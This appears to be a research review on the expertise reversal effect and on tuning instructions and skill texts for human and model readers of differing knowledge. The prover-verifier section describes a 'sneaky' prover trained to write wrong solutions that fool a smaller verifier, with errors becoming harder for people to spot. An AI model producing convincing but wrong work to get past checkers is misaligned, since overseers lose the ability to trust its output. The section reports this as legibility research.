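Teaching that helps beginners can hold back people who already know the subject. Psychologists call this the expertise reversal effect, and *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction* (Kalyuga, 2007) dates research on it to the mid-1990s. "Expertise" here means knowledge of the subject being taught, so a university student can be an expert in one experiment and a novice in another.

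The usual explanation involves working memory, the small store in which people hold information while they think. A novice must keep track of unfamiliar terms and work out how they connect, and a full explanation does some of that work for them. A more knowledgeable person already has the connections in long-term memory. *The Expertise Reversal Effect* (Kalyuga, 2009) describes how methods designed for beginners can then use up working memory for no benefit, for example because the person has to match each sentence to something they already know. In the four-step example, *d* is this harm from redundant words.

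Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All* summarizes a 2025 meta-analysis by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod, which combined 176 results from 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants. Learners with little prior knowledge scored 0.505 standard deviations higher with more support, while learners with a lot of prior knowledge scored 0.428 standard deviations higher with less. If scores follow a bell curve, the average novice with more support outscored about 69% of novices with less, and the average knowledgeable learner with less support outscored about 67% of those with more. The effect was strongest in higher education and weaker in languages and the humanities.

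Knowledgeable people seem to lose almost as much from extra support as novices gain. The results for models were less consistent. gpt-5.4 did better with a more explicit spreadsheet skill, but in the clearest case of harm from over-explanation, redundant checks used up Gemini's steps.

The human figures may not apply to written instructions, because "support" covers more than the amount of text. Lessons with less support often leave people to solve problems themselves, so experts may be gaining from the practice. They may also be less bored, and Learning and the Brain notes that sitting through the basics can reduce an expert's sense of autonomy. These experiments also mostly measure learning, whereas someone using a manual on the job can skip the paragraphs they don't need.

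Some of the evidence comes from texts. *Greater Cognitive Effort for Better Learning* cites several studies in which readers who knew little about the subject understood an elaborated text better, while those who knew enough understood a less elaborated one better. In another study it cites, a long verbal explanation of an equation didn't help advanced students, who could understand the equation without it.

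Other results conflict with this. *The Effects of Question Prompts and Worked Examples* describes research in which worked examples were especially good for teaching mathematical argument to students with *more* prior knowledge. *The influence of the order and congruency*, a paper on correct and incorrect worked examples, lists a few studies that found no reversal. Some of them split participants at the median pretest score, which can put people with similar knowledge into different groups and hide a real effect.

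### Leaving gaps for the reader to fill

McNamara, Kintsch and colleagues (1996) ran one of the best-known experiments on this question. In *Are Good Texts Always Better*, they gave students versions of science texts that differed in coherence, which is how fully a text states the links between its ideas. To make a version more coherent, they replaced pronouns with the nouns they stood for, tied new concepts to familiar ones, and added headings and sentences that connected each paragraph to the topic.

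Long, Wilson and colleagues (2006), in *Assessing Text Representations With Recognition*, made similar changes to plot summaries from *Star Trek*. The sparser version used "Geordi", "LaForge" and "the chief engineer" without saying that they were the same person. A fan of the series would not notice the omission, but a newcomer might think they were three characters.

McNamara and colleagues ran two experiments. In the first, middle school students recalled more from a coherent text. In the second, each student read one of four versions with different levels of coherence, and the researchers compared students who knew a lot about the topic with students who knew little. The better version depended on both the student and the test:

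- On recall, students at both levels of knowledge did better with a coherent text.
- On questions that required an inference, knowledgeable students did better with a sparser text.
- Knowledgeable students also did better with a sparser text when they had to sort key words from the topic into groups, a test of how well they had organized the ideas.
- On at least some of the tests of deeper understanding, students who knew little did better with a coherent text.

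McNamara and colleagues' explanation is that a gap in a text makes readers draw on what they already know. Knowledgeable readers fill the gap and so connect the new material to their existing knowledge, while readers without that knowledge can't fill it. Editing Research's *How Less Clarity Could Improve Active Processing* (2022) suggests that writers of educational texts could leave out some linking words, such as "therefore", and let students make the connection. This is only safe if the students know enough to make the connection.

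In this explanation, a sparse text helps because the effort of filling in what is missing leaves the reader with a better understanding, whereas in the working-memory explanation it helps by leaving out extra words that do harm. A model that reads a skill document doesn't get the benefit of that effort, since it keeps nothing from it once the task is over. So the result gives little reason to expect a sparse text to suit a strong model. The result might matter more when a model trains on a text, though a model in training usually learns to reproduce the text and doesn't have to fill in what is missing.

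The advantage of sparser texts is also inconsistent. Long and colleagues compared this study with two others by McNamara and found three patterns on tests of deeper understanding. Sometimes the sparser text helped knowledgeable readers and hurt the others, and sometimes it helped knowledgeable readers without affecting the others. Sometimes coherence made no difference to anyone, as on some measures in the 1996 study. In Long and colleagues' own experiments, the effect of coherence on how vividly people remembered the stories depended on how well they knew the series, even though the two versions differed by only about 34 words on average.

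When someone tunes a text on human readers, the choice of test could determine which draft they keep. Scoring drafts by recall would have favored the coherent science text for every student, while scoring them by inference questions might have favored a sparser text for the knowledgeable students.

### What expert writers leave out

Experts may unintentionally leave gaps in their explanations because they no longer notice everything they do. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could recover this unstated knowledge from experts' behavior.

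Cho and colleagues used conversations between mathematics tutors and pupils in the first five grades. Each conversation ended with a pupil's mistake, a novice tutor's reply and the reply an expert would have given. Earlier researchers had also interviewed four expert tutors and turned their accounts into a three-step guide. Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o 320 of the conversations and asked it to write out the experts' thinking as a series of steps. For comparison, GPT-4o also wrote one guide without seeing any conversations and another limited to three steps.

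They then recruited people who had never tutored mathematics, gave each person one guide or none, and asked them to reply to five mistakes. The final analysis included 456 participants. GPT-4o rated each reply from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring. The last column shows how much higher the experts' replies to the same mistakes scored than the participants' replies, averaged over the two ratings.

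| Guide | Steps | Experts' lead over novices |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.84 |
| From interviews with experts | 3 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o, without conversations | 9 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o, with conversations, limited to three steps | 3 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o, with conversations, no limit | 8 | −0.09 |

Only the guide in the last row did significantly better than the one from the interviews. More steps alone weren't enough, since the nine-step guide did no better than the experts' own. Access to the conversations alone wasn't enough either, because the advantage disappeared when GPT-4o had to fit its findings into three steps. But each row comes from a single version of the guide, so the difference may be due to the best guide's particular wording.

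The best guide mostly added encouragement. Its advantage over the interview guide was significant for caring but not for usefulness. Its second step tells the tutor to begin by acknowledging the pupil's effort, and about 60% of the replies from people who used it opened with something like "Great job", compared with about 40% for the nine-step guide. The experts' guide also includes encouraging and motivating the pupil, but only as two of the options in its second and third steps, which offer ten each, so a novice could easily overlook them. The best guide made encouragement a required step, much as Lan and colleagues turned options into required steps when they repaired skills for weak agents.

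The paper's title therefore claims more than the experiment shows. Advice to encourage pupils is also easy to find elsewhere. When GPT-4o wrote the replies itself, its overall scores with general tips from two university teaching websites were not significantly different from its scores with the best guide, although the replies were less useful. Eight people with tutoring experience agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's overall ratings of the replies (a correlation of 0.71), but less well on usefulness (0.54). The experiment measured only the quality of the replies and did not test whether pupils learn from them.

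The finding still matters for tuning, because an expert's draft with a gap like this could work for a strong tuning reader but fail with novices.

### Explanations written for a named level

A writer can tell a model who the reader is instead of tuning a text on a particular reader. In *ELI-WHY* (2025), Joshi, He and colleagues had GPT-4 explain the answers to "why" questions for adults with an elementary school, high school or graduate education. For 400 questions, three people then read each explanation without knowing its intended level and chose the level that seemed to fit best, with the majority deciding.

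The chosen level matched the intended one about half the time, compared with a third for random guessing. Most explanations seemed right for high school, whatever level GPT-4 was aiming for. For 40 questions, the researchers also collected explanations from the web, which matched 79% of the time. The web texts had an advantage because the researchers picked them by hand for each level, and many came from places that already had the right readers, such as academic journals or a forum for simple explanations.

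In a second experiment, people judged GPT-4's explanations to be about 20% less suited to their own needs, on average, than the ones from the web. The difference was larger for people with a high school or graduate education than for those with an elementary education.

GPT-4's explanations also grew longer with the reader's education, from an average of 4.6 sentences for elementary school to 7.1 for high school and 8.5 for graduates. The readers who knew least got the least text, although research on expertise reversal suggests they need the most support. Shorter text may be reasonable for "why" questions, where a simple answer can omit technical facts, but instructions for a task still need every step when the reader is a beginner.

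GPT-4 is now an old model. Panigrahi and August (2026), in *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose*, ran a harder test on newer ones, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Each model answered 98 scientific questions at five levels, for a college student, a junior PhD student, a senior PhD student, a postdoctoral researcher and a senior researcher. The researchers checked whether three things increased at each level:

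- jargon, meaning the share of words that aren't on a list of 3,000 familiar ones
- information, meaning the number of separate facts, as counted by GPT-4.1
- length in characters.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best at controlling jargon, but jargon rose at every level for only 46% of questions. The amount of information rose at every level for 33%. The measure is strict, since a question counts only if all four increases occur. If each increase had a 50% chance, all four would occur for about 6% of questions. A model would reach 46% if it got each increase right about 82% of the time, independently of the others.

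The models had the most trouble at the top of the range. Between the postdoctoral and senior levels, Claude Sonnet 4.5 increased the jargon for only 55% of questions, barely better than chance. This may be partly because these two readers would want nearly the same text. However, the overall findings held when Panigrahi and August used a wider range of readers, from a child to an expert.

Length was much easier to control. DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote a longer answer at each successive level for 99% of questions. But the test counts a longer answer as a more complex one, so a model that spelled out more for a college student than for a PhD student would score lower. Panigrahi and August acknowledge that simpler text can be longer, because explaining a difficult idea may take extra words. Neither their measures nor those in *ELI-WHY* count the steps an answer states, so both studies test whether a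 model can change how technical its text is but provide little evidence about whether it can change how explicit it is.

Readers can also choose their own level of complexity. In a trial, Panigrahi and August gave 16 people, mostly from science and engineering, a slider that changed the complexity of an answer. Thirteen liked the flexibility, and ten wanted the levels to be more distinct.

### Highly rated explanations that didn't help

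Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, measured how well people performed after reading an explanation. They taught people a strategy for finding the one faulty gate in an electrical circuit. Each test divides the gates into two groups and shows which group contains the fault, so the best first test divides them as evenly as possible. If *p* is the share of gates in the smaller group, the information from a test is

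H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

A test that divides eight gates four and four gives 1 bit of information, while one that divides them one and seven gives 0.54 bits. The researchers scored each choice this way, then rescaled the scores so that the best available test always received a 1.

To produce the explanations, a program learned the strategy as a set of logical rules, two models described the rules in English, and another model turned the descriptions into an explanation. Three models acting as judges rated these explanations above ones that a model had written without the descriptions. On two tasks from earlier research, the judges also rated these explanations above human-made templates that had helped people learn.

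The trial had 144 participants. Forty practised with feedback but no explanation, 62 also got the model-written explanations, and 42 got brief ones written by experts. All then answered 15 questions about circuits, blocked water pipes and finding a number in an ordered list. The groups did not differ significantly on any of the three topics.

The researchers then looked separately at the 56 people who had done best on their first trial. On circuits, those given the expert explanations scored 1.08 standard deviations higher than those given no explanations, and 0.97 higher than those given the model's. The model's explanations were no better than none. This result is tentative because the researchers had not planned the comparison, the three groups were small and a single trial is a rough measure of ability. They also tried dividing the data by reading time and difficulty, which makes a chance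 finding more likely.

This looks like expertise reversal, in which stronger learners do better with less text. The expert explained how to choose a test in about 40 words, telling people to compare the sizes of the two groups for each test and pick the test whose smaller group is largest. The model's explanation was about 300 words long. It introduced four named tools, such as the "Circuit Divider" and the "Group Size Calculator", gave five steps for using them, and explained several times why a balanced division is best.

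But the longer text wasn't always more explicit. The expert gave a procedure for dividing the gates: start at the test point, trace the cables backwards, and mark each gate whose power all flows through that point. The model's text listed the checks a person should make but didn't include instructions for making them.

The model's explanation also seems wrong for some circuits. Suppose gates 1 and 2 both feed gate 3, which feeds the lightbulb, and someone tests the cable leaving gate 1 by supplying power to it. If the bulb lights, gate 1 must be faulty. The expert's procedure correctly separates gate 1 from the other two. Read literally, the model's explanation rules out none of the three gates, because gate 3 also gets power from gate 2.

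Ai and colleagues had checked the highest-rated explanations by hand before choosing this one, because the judges often missed errors. Two of the three judges gave scores of 8 and 9 to another explanation that relied on a false assumption about how circuits branch. The trial therefore can't separate the effect of too much text from the effect of unclear or mistaken text, and the judges' ratings were a poor measure of either problem.

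## Using a model reader to stand in for people

Testing every draft on people is slow and expensive, so a writer may tune the text on a weak model instead, assuming that whatever helps the model will also help a human beginner. The weak model can be a small one that lacks the knowledge or a strong one told to act like a novice. The best evidence for using small models comes from a 2024 OpenAI experiment. Telling a strong model to act like a novice works much less well.

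### A small model that checks a large model's work

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, first rewarded a model from the GPT-4 family only for getting school mathematics problems right. Its solutions became longer, then largely unintelligible, although the answers were still correct. OpenAI's summary of the research, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), reports that people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors when judging these solutions as when judging less optimized ones.

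To prevent this, Kirchner and colleagues added a much smaller model, the verifier, whose pretraining had used about a thousandth as much computation. The large model, the prover, had to write solutions that the verifier could check. Both models restarted from their original weights in each round:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using a balanced mix from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds.
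2. The prover writes solutions in a randomly chosen role. In the helpful role, it earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier rates highly. In the sneaky role, it earns a reward for wrong solutions that the verifier rates highly.
3. The new solutions, including the wrong ones that fooled the verifier, go into the verifier's training material for the next round.

Let *V*′ be the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score in its batch. The reward is

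- *V*′ if *V*′ is positive and the answer fits the role
- −*V*′ if *V*′ is positive and the answer doesn't fit the role
- −1 if *V*′ is zero or negative.

A helpful prover therefore gets −1 for a correct solution that the verifier finds less convincing than average, but only −0.5 for a wrong solution with a *V*′ of 0.5. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first, but it worked worse. They suspect that the two roles developed different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart by style without looking for errors.

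Seventy-five people then had 45 seconds per solution to judge whether it was correct, and they made 15,983 judgments in total. Over the rounds, they became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, they judged these about as well as solutions from the original model, which solved far fewer problems. The method made the model better at mathematics while keeping its work about as easy to check.

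OpenAI also reports that the model trained for legibility improved in accuracy only half as much as it would have if trained only for correct answers. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the accuracies at about 60% with legibility training and 80% without it. Researchers call this loss the legibility tax.

One of OpenAI's examples fits the conjecture that a weak reader makes a text more explicit. The original model works out the age of a girl's father in two lines of arithmetic. After one round of training, its solution also restates each fact from the problem and explains where each number comes from.

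### How weak the verifier should be

Training went similarly with verifiers from about a thousandth to a sixtieth of the prover's size, measured by pretraining computation. Training became unstable with a verifier a ten-thousandth of the prover's size, and the solutions degenerated into repetitive nonsense. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to follow, and the verifier didn't get better at resisting tricks. Kirchner and colleagues say poor training settings could explain both failures.

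The equal-sized verifier is the closest thing here to a test of whether tuning on a weak reader suits people better than tuning on a strong one. But its human results come from a flawed pilot, in which ten people saw the rounds in order over a month and may have improved with practice or become tired. The same pilot produced the finding that the sneaky prover's errors became harder for people to spot. The main human test used only solutions tuned on the thousandth-sized verifier.

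The verifier and the people also both judged finished solutions. Neither had to use the text to do a new task, so a text that is easy to check might still be a poor lesson or set of instructions.

### Solving first and rewriting afterwards

Kirchner and colleagues suggested that one model could solve the problem and another could rewrite its solution in a form that can be checked. Kim and Lee tried this in February 2026. They first trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to solve school mathematics problems, then froze it. They trained copies of the same base model to rewrite the solver's solutions in one of two roles. The faithful translator had to keep the solver's answer and convince a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier. The sneaky translator saw the correct answer and had to argue convincingly for a different one.

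The solver got 57.0% of the test problems right, and the faithful translator's versions got 56.9% right. The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. A model given ordinary prover-verifier training got only 22.3% right. This comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of separating solving from translating because, as Kim and Lee acknowledge, that model had no chance to reason before writing its checkable solution.

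A faithful translator also has to keep the solver's wrong answers, which here were 43% of the total. Kim and Lee's reward penalizes the translator for making a wrong answer unusually convincing, but they ran no human tests, so they did not check whether people would notice the errors. The rewritten solutions generally became shorter and more structured over the rounds, so tuning on a weak reader doesn't always make a text longer.

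### Science news tuned on simulated readers

Soós, Jiang and Wu (2026), in *KnowledgeGain*, tried to improve science news by measuring what people learn from it. A reader answers six questions before and after reading, and each question has an "I do not know" option. The raw gain is the score after reading minus the score before. The normalized gain is

(score after − score before) / (1 − score before),

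which is the share of the possible improvement that the reader achieved.

They first tested 30 undergraduates in science and engineering on 30 topics. The students gained 58.6 percentage points from news articles, 54.0 from research abstracts and 26.7 from social media posts. Soós and colleagues sorted the students into five types, such as "heavy abstainer" and "overconfident misreader", and simulated readers of each type in the same proportions. A simulated reader works like this:

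1. The model answers the questions from background knowledge, following a description of its type. If it rates a topic as unfamiliar, its answer is "I do not know".
2. It reads the article and writes two versions of what the reader might remember, with a probability for each. The program picks one.
3. It sees only that memory and gives a probability for each possible answer. The program draws the final answer from those probabilities.

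The table shows how each addition changed the answers, in per cent.

| Reader | Correct | Wrong | "I do not know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 35.2 | 40.7 | 24.1 |
| Model answering directly | 91.6 | 8.4 | 0.0 |
| With reader types | 90.2 | 9.8 | 0.0 |
| And a limited memory | 77.6 | 22.4 | 0.0 |
| And an "I do not know" option | 52.9 | 8.5 | 38.6 |
| And answers drawn from probabilities | 38.2 | 31.0 | 30.8 |

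The type descriptions, which instructed the model to skim, forget details or guess, lowered its accuracy by only 1.4 points. Limiting what it could see and how it could answer lowered accuracy much more. With all the additions, the simulated readers answered correctly about as often as people, but the correlation between simulated and human gains from a text was only 0.26.

Soós and colleagues used the simulated gain as a filter instead of a reward for reinforcement learning. They generated several articles for each abstract, kept those with a positive simulated gain, and trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write similar ones. They then tested its articles on people, using 20 topics and 640 readings, and compared them with articles from an untrained model of the same size working as an agent.

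| Articles from | Score before | Score after | Raw gain | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 41.0% | 85.5% | 44.6 points | 0.719 |
| Model trained on filtered articles | 42.4% | 88.1% | 45.7 points | 0.777 |

The difference in normalized gain was barely significant (*p* = 0.048), and the difference in raw gain was not significant. People preferred the trained model's articles in 87% of comparisons.

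This doesn't show that the simulated readers helped, because training on good articles might have had the same effect without the filter. Soós and colleagues trained a model on unfiltered articles, but they compared it with the filtered version only on simulated readers, whose gain rose from 0.149 to 0.168. They recommend using simulated readers during development and people for the final test.

### Lacking knowledge and pretending to lack it

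When a text leaves out a step, a small model that doesn't know the step will fail, so the tuning loop can find the gap. A strong model playing a beginner still knows the step and may fill it in without being told. To imitate the beginner well, it has to work out which steps a beginner would miss and then fail at those. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a model can't "unknow" what it has learned, so its expert knowledge still shapes its reasoning when it plays a novice.

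In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, Balog and Bakken (2026) compared models acting as pupils with 2,359 real Norwegian pupils on reading tests. The pupils in the comparison group averaged 68.7%. Six models told to answer like a typical 10- or 11-year-old who might get things wrong scored between 95.6% and 98.5%. Within the GPT and Gemini families, the more capable model matched the pupils less closely.

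Balog and Bakken then had each model write down at most four facts from the text and answer from those alone. This brought the average scores to within 3 to 13 points of the pupils'. Keeping four random facts worked about as well as keeping the four most important ones, so the improvement came mainly from limiting the number of facts.

But the models still didn't get the same questions wrong as the pupils. Question difficulty for the models correlated with difficulty for the pupils at 0.22 to 0.38, compared with 0.90 between two groups of pupils. Random guessing achieved 0.41, presumably because true-or-false questions are easier to guess. Flipping some of a model's correct answers at random also matches the pupils' average but doesn't show which questions are hard. A stand-in used for tuning has to fail on the same questions as people, because matching only their failure rate doesn't show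 which passage needs more explanation.

Role-playing also tends to break down in conversation. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska, 2026) studied simulated pupils whose instructions listed what they knew and which misconceptions they held. In 130 conversations chosen because they contained errors, the most common error was that the pupil knew too much or used a method it wasn't supposed to know. When the researchers replayed subtraction cases where GPT-5.3-chat had made this kind of mistake, the model broke its role 62% of the time when given only the teacher's question and 70 to 90% of the time when also given the conversation.

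More capable models generally kept to their roles better in this test, the opposite of Balog and Bakken's result. A detailed profile may give a capable model clearer instructions than "act like a 10-year-old". The test cases were also ones that GPT-5.3-chat had failed, which may make the other models look better by comparison. More reasoning didn't help, and in conversations it made GPT-5.5 slightly worse.

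A model playing a novice may give the answers a novice would give without reasoning like one. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) found that models playing novices were more coherent, wordy and focused on the solution than real learners. Using their reasoning to decide what a tuned text should explain could miss the false starts where a person would need help.

### Small models as substitutes for novices

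A model that really is weaker can be a better match, depending on the task. In *LEVANTE-bench* (2026), the smallest models' errors most resembled those of lower-ability children in mathematics, sentence understanding and reasoning about other people's thoughts. This pattern did not appear for vocabulary or for puzzles about completing a grid of shapes. Another option is to remove knowledge from a larger model's weights, as *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes.

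A weaker model can be worse than a stronger one at judging what people find difficult. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked more than 20 models to rate the difficulty of real exam questions. The ratings had an average correlation of 0.28 with the difficulty measured on students. GPT-4.1 did best, at 0.44, while the small Llama2-7B reached only 0.04. Averaging each model's ratings over several imagined student ability levels raised the overall correlation to 0.35. The models' own errors matched the students' difficulties even less well than their ratings did.

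### What readers find worth marking

Two studies of a website where people highlight passages for their own purposes show another difference between model and human readers. In *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026) asked 18 models to rank the sentences in web documents by importance. They compared the top fifth of each ranking with equally large samples of what readers had marked, correcting for sentence position and length.

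GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 agreed with each other more than two readers did on 79 of 90 documents. In a typical document of 70 sentences, where each model and reader chose 14, the two models shared 8.7 choices and two readers shared 4.1. Much of that overlap came from the sentences' position and length. After correcting for both, the models shared 2.8 more sentences than expected and the readers 0.6 more. Treating the models' choices the same way as the readers' halved the gap in agreement. Part of the remaining gap may be because the models had an instruction and the readers didn't.

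A panel of several strong models would give much less variety than several people. The smallest models agreed with each other no more than people did, but they were not better substitutes for people, because an 8-billion-parameter model had the lowest agreement with readers, at 0.006 on a scale where two readers scored 0.040. The best of the 18 models reached 0.047, which is not detectably higher than the readers' score.

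In October, *More Reader Data or a Better Teacher?* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) tested seven newer models on 215 pages. It scored each ranking of sentences using average precision, which is 1 if the sentences readers marked most all come first.

| Ranking | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Sentences in their original order | 0.251 |
| Best single new model (GPT-6 Astra) | 0.374 |
| Seven new models combined, with sentence position | 0.393 |
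| 3-billion-parameter model trained on highlights | 0.435 |
| Half of the readers predicting the other half | 0.514 |

GPT-6 Astra scored only 0.016 higher than the best model from July at predicting which sentences readers highlight. Asking it for the sentences a typical reader would highlight, instead of the most important ones, lowered its score by 0.041. A small model trained on data from real readers did better than any of the new models, alone or combined. Highlights show what people want to keep, which may not be what they need explained. Still, the result suggests that a few thousand pages of data from the intended audience can help more than a stronger model.

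The small trained model again scored higher than the combined models on 131 new pages. But Nakayashiki and Watanabe treated these results as descriptive because, by a rule they had set in advance, the sample was too small to confirm the differences they cared about.

### Checking a stand-in on a small group of people

Before relying on a model reader, it is worth testing whether it can predict which of two drafts will work better for people:

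1. Choose two drafts that the model reader clearly separates, such as the starting draft and the tuned one. Write down the difference in success that it predicts.
2. Recruit people from the intended audience and assign each person at random to one draft. If the budget allows, give a third group no text, to find out whether either draft does harm.
3. Give everyone the same new tasks and the same time limit. Score what they do with the text, since high ratings don't guarantee that it helps.
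4. Compare the difference between the groups with the prediction. Check also whether people and the model reader fail on the same tasks.
5. Repeat the test with other pairs of drafts, and again after a long period of tuning, because the writer may have learned to exploit the model reader's habits.

Testing several pairs matters because a coin toss would pick the better draft in a single pair half the time, but would be right for five pairs in a row only once in 32 attempts.

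The number of people depends mostly on the difference to be detected. Suppose 60% of people succeed with the starting draft, and the model reader predicts 75% with the tuned one. If each person does one task, the number needed in each group is about

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

= 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.1875) / 0.15² ≈ 150.

The 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size at the usual 5% significance level. The test would need 300 people in total.

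Giving each person several tasks reduces the number of people needed, but ten tasks from one person give less information than one task from each of ten people, because some people do better than others across tasks. If *m* is the number of tasks per person and ρ is the correlation between one person's results on different tasks, the number needed is multiplied by [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ] / *m*. With ten tasks and a correlation of 0.2, this is 0.28, so 42 people per group would be enough, or 84 in total. A pilot study can provide a better estimate of ρ.

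Detecting small differences takes far more people. The same test would need about 410 people per group to detect a rise from 60% to 65%, even if each person did ten tasks.

If each person could use both drafts, for five tasks each, the comparison would cancel out most of the differences between people. Under the same assumptions, about 24 people in total would then be enough to detect the 15-point difference. This design works for separate explanations of separate topics, where each person can read one version of each, but not for two drafts of the same instructions, because people would remember the first draft while using the second.

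A result that isn't statistically significant can still be evidence against the model reader's prediction. With 42 people per group, the 95% confidence interval extends about 10 points either side of the measured difference. If the tuned draft raised people's success by only 3 points, the interval would run from about −7 to 13. The model reader's prediction of 15 points would fall outside that range, but it would still be unclear whether the tuned draft helps people at all.

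## Choosing the tuning reader for a mixed or unknown audience

A company may give the same instruction file to several models, and the author of a public skill can't know which models will load it. There are four main ways to tune a text for such an audience.

| Option | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Tune on the audience | A tuning run for each audience, at that model's price | The text may suit no other reader |
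| Tune on a weaker reader, with a strong writer | Usually the least, since the cheap model does most of the work | The text can include workarounds that make a stronger reader worse |
| Tune on a panel of readers | About as much as a tuning run on every member | The text is a compromise, and readers outside the panel may gain nothing |
| Keep separate versions or layers of detail | Several texts to tune and update | A reader gets the wrong version, or never opens the layer it needs |

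When the audience is one known model that succeeds often enough to separate good drafts from bad, tuning on that model is the obvious choice. It is still worth paying for a strong model to write the text, because this doesn't make the finished text more expensive to use. When Yang and colleagues had models write their own edits, they got 56 to 74% of the gains they got with a stronger writer. But text tuned on one model may make others perform worse. In *No Loss, No Gain*, a few prompts tuned on DeepSeek-V3 gave other models lower scores than the starting prompt did.

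Tuning on a weaker reader with a strong writer worked about as well in Oved and colleagues' tests, but it may be riskier for agents with long tasks. In spreadsheet work, for example, a small model's skills made Gemini perform worse.

### One text for three readers

Suppose three models will use a text equally often, and there are three candidate texts. The scores are invented.

| Reader | No text | Text A | Text B | Text C | Text tuned on this reader |
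|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 32 | 28 | 48 | 38 | 50 |
| Middle | 55 | 73 | 62 | 66 | 75 |
| Strong | 80 | 94 | 68 | 84 | 95 |
| Average | 55.7 | 65.0 | 59.3 | 62.7 | 73.3 |
| Lowest score | 32 | 28 | 48 | 38 | 50 |
| Largest regret | 20 | 22 | 27 | 12 | 0 |

Text A has the highest average score, text B has the highest minimum score, and text C has the smallest maximum regret. Only text C helps all three readers, since text A leaves the weak reader worse off than no text and text B does the same to the strong reader.

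Choosing the text with the best average is right when the mix of readers is known and all failures are about equally bad. The average should weight each reader by its share of uses. If the middle and strong readers split the remaining uses equally, text A has the best average when the weak reader accounts for less than 46% of uses, text C between 46% and 50%, and text B above 50%.

Choosing the text with the best lowest score across readers suits a text that every reader has to be able to follow, such as safety instructions. This rule fails if one reader can't do the task at all. If that reader scores about 5 with every text, the rule selects whichever text happens to give it a 6, however badly the other readers do.

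For an unknown audience, a good choice is the tuning reader whose text has the smallest largest regret, where regret is how far a reader falls short of what it could achieve. A reader that fails with every text has almost no regret, so it doesn't affect the choice. But measuring regret requires a text tuned on each reader, and anyone who has those texts could give each reader its own and average 73.3. The rule is therefore mainly useful when texts can't be matched to readers, as with a public skill. In that case, the three models stand in for the many that might load it.

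The lowest score and the largest regret each depend on a single reader's result, so they need more test tasks than the average does.

### Panels of readers

A panel's members can supply the attempts the writer learns from, or their scores can decide which drafts to keep. Belikova, Parchiev and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents*, tested the first approach by having models revise skills for office and technical work, such as editing spreadsheets and querying databases, using records of other models' attempts. Skills built from several models' records scored 73.1% across models, compared with 36.0% to 59.4% for skills built from one model's records. Among the single models, weaker ones produced more transferable skills than stronger ones. The researchers suggest that imperfect attempts are more informative.

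The panel didn't choose between drafts, so the result is only indirect evidence for tuning on several readers. The variety of tasks also mattered. Belikova and colleagues compared skills built from one task or from five, using five revision methods and the same model to attempt the tasks. With three of the methods, the five-task skills gained more on new tasks. With the best one, they gained 18.0 points, while the one-task skills lost 1.4.

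Readers in a mixed audience may also use a text for different purposes. A skill for PDF files gained 11.7 points when tuned for project managers' tasks and 6.2 when tuned for data scientists' tasks. When the researchers swapped the two tuned versions, each lowered scores by 4.8 to 7.5 points.

Seeth, Kempkes and colleagues (2026) tuned an image instead of a text in *SKILL.PNG*, using results from a panel of models to decide what to keep. The image looks like random noise, and a program adjusts its pixels to make the models more likely to answer correctly. An image tuned on Qwen3.5-4B alone changed Gemma-4-E4B's scores by less than 2 points. An image tuned on both models raised Gemma's scores by 11.7 to 35.1 points on three of four benchmarks, and Qwen scored higher on all four with this image than with the one tuned on Qwen alone. But the shared image did not improve the scores of two models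 outside the panel.

An image can carry signals that only its tuning readers respond to. When Seeth and colleagues asked models what the joint image showed, the two models in the tuning panel called it noise or corrupted in 1% and 3% of their answers, while the two other models did so in 77% and 32%. A text might therefore transfer more widely, but a text skill tuned on Qwen3.5-4B alone didn't transfer much better. It raised the other three models' scores by 1.9 to 5.9 points on one benchmark and made no significant difference on the other benchmarks.

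One reader on the panel can dominate the tuning if its scores change more than the others'. Seeth and colleagues prevented this by scaling each model's influence on the pixels to the same size. When tuning a text, dividing each reader's change in score by the typical size of its changes would have a similar effect.

The rule for accepting an edit also matters. Suppose an edit truly raises each of three readers' scores by 3 points, and each measured change has an independent standard error of 3 points. The edit passes 60% of the time if all three measured scores have to rise, and 96% of the time if only their average has to rise. But an edit that has no effect passes 12.5% of the time under the first rule and 50% under the second.

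No panel can include every future reader, so it makes sense to leave one model out of the tuning and test the finished text on it. Lesort and colleagues found with their chess prompts that a large gain on the tuning readers doesn't guarantee a gain on other readers.

### Theory about teaching different learners at once

Machine teaching is the study of how to choose the smallest set of examples that teaches a learner a given concept. In *No Learner Left Behind*, Zhu, Liu and Lopes (2017) asked how many examples a teacher needs if every learner gets the same ones and even the worst learner must end up close to the truth. They proved that, for two simple kinds of learner, the number of examples depends on how much the learners differ, not on how many learners there are.

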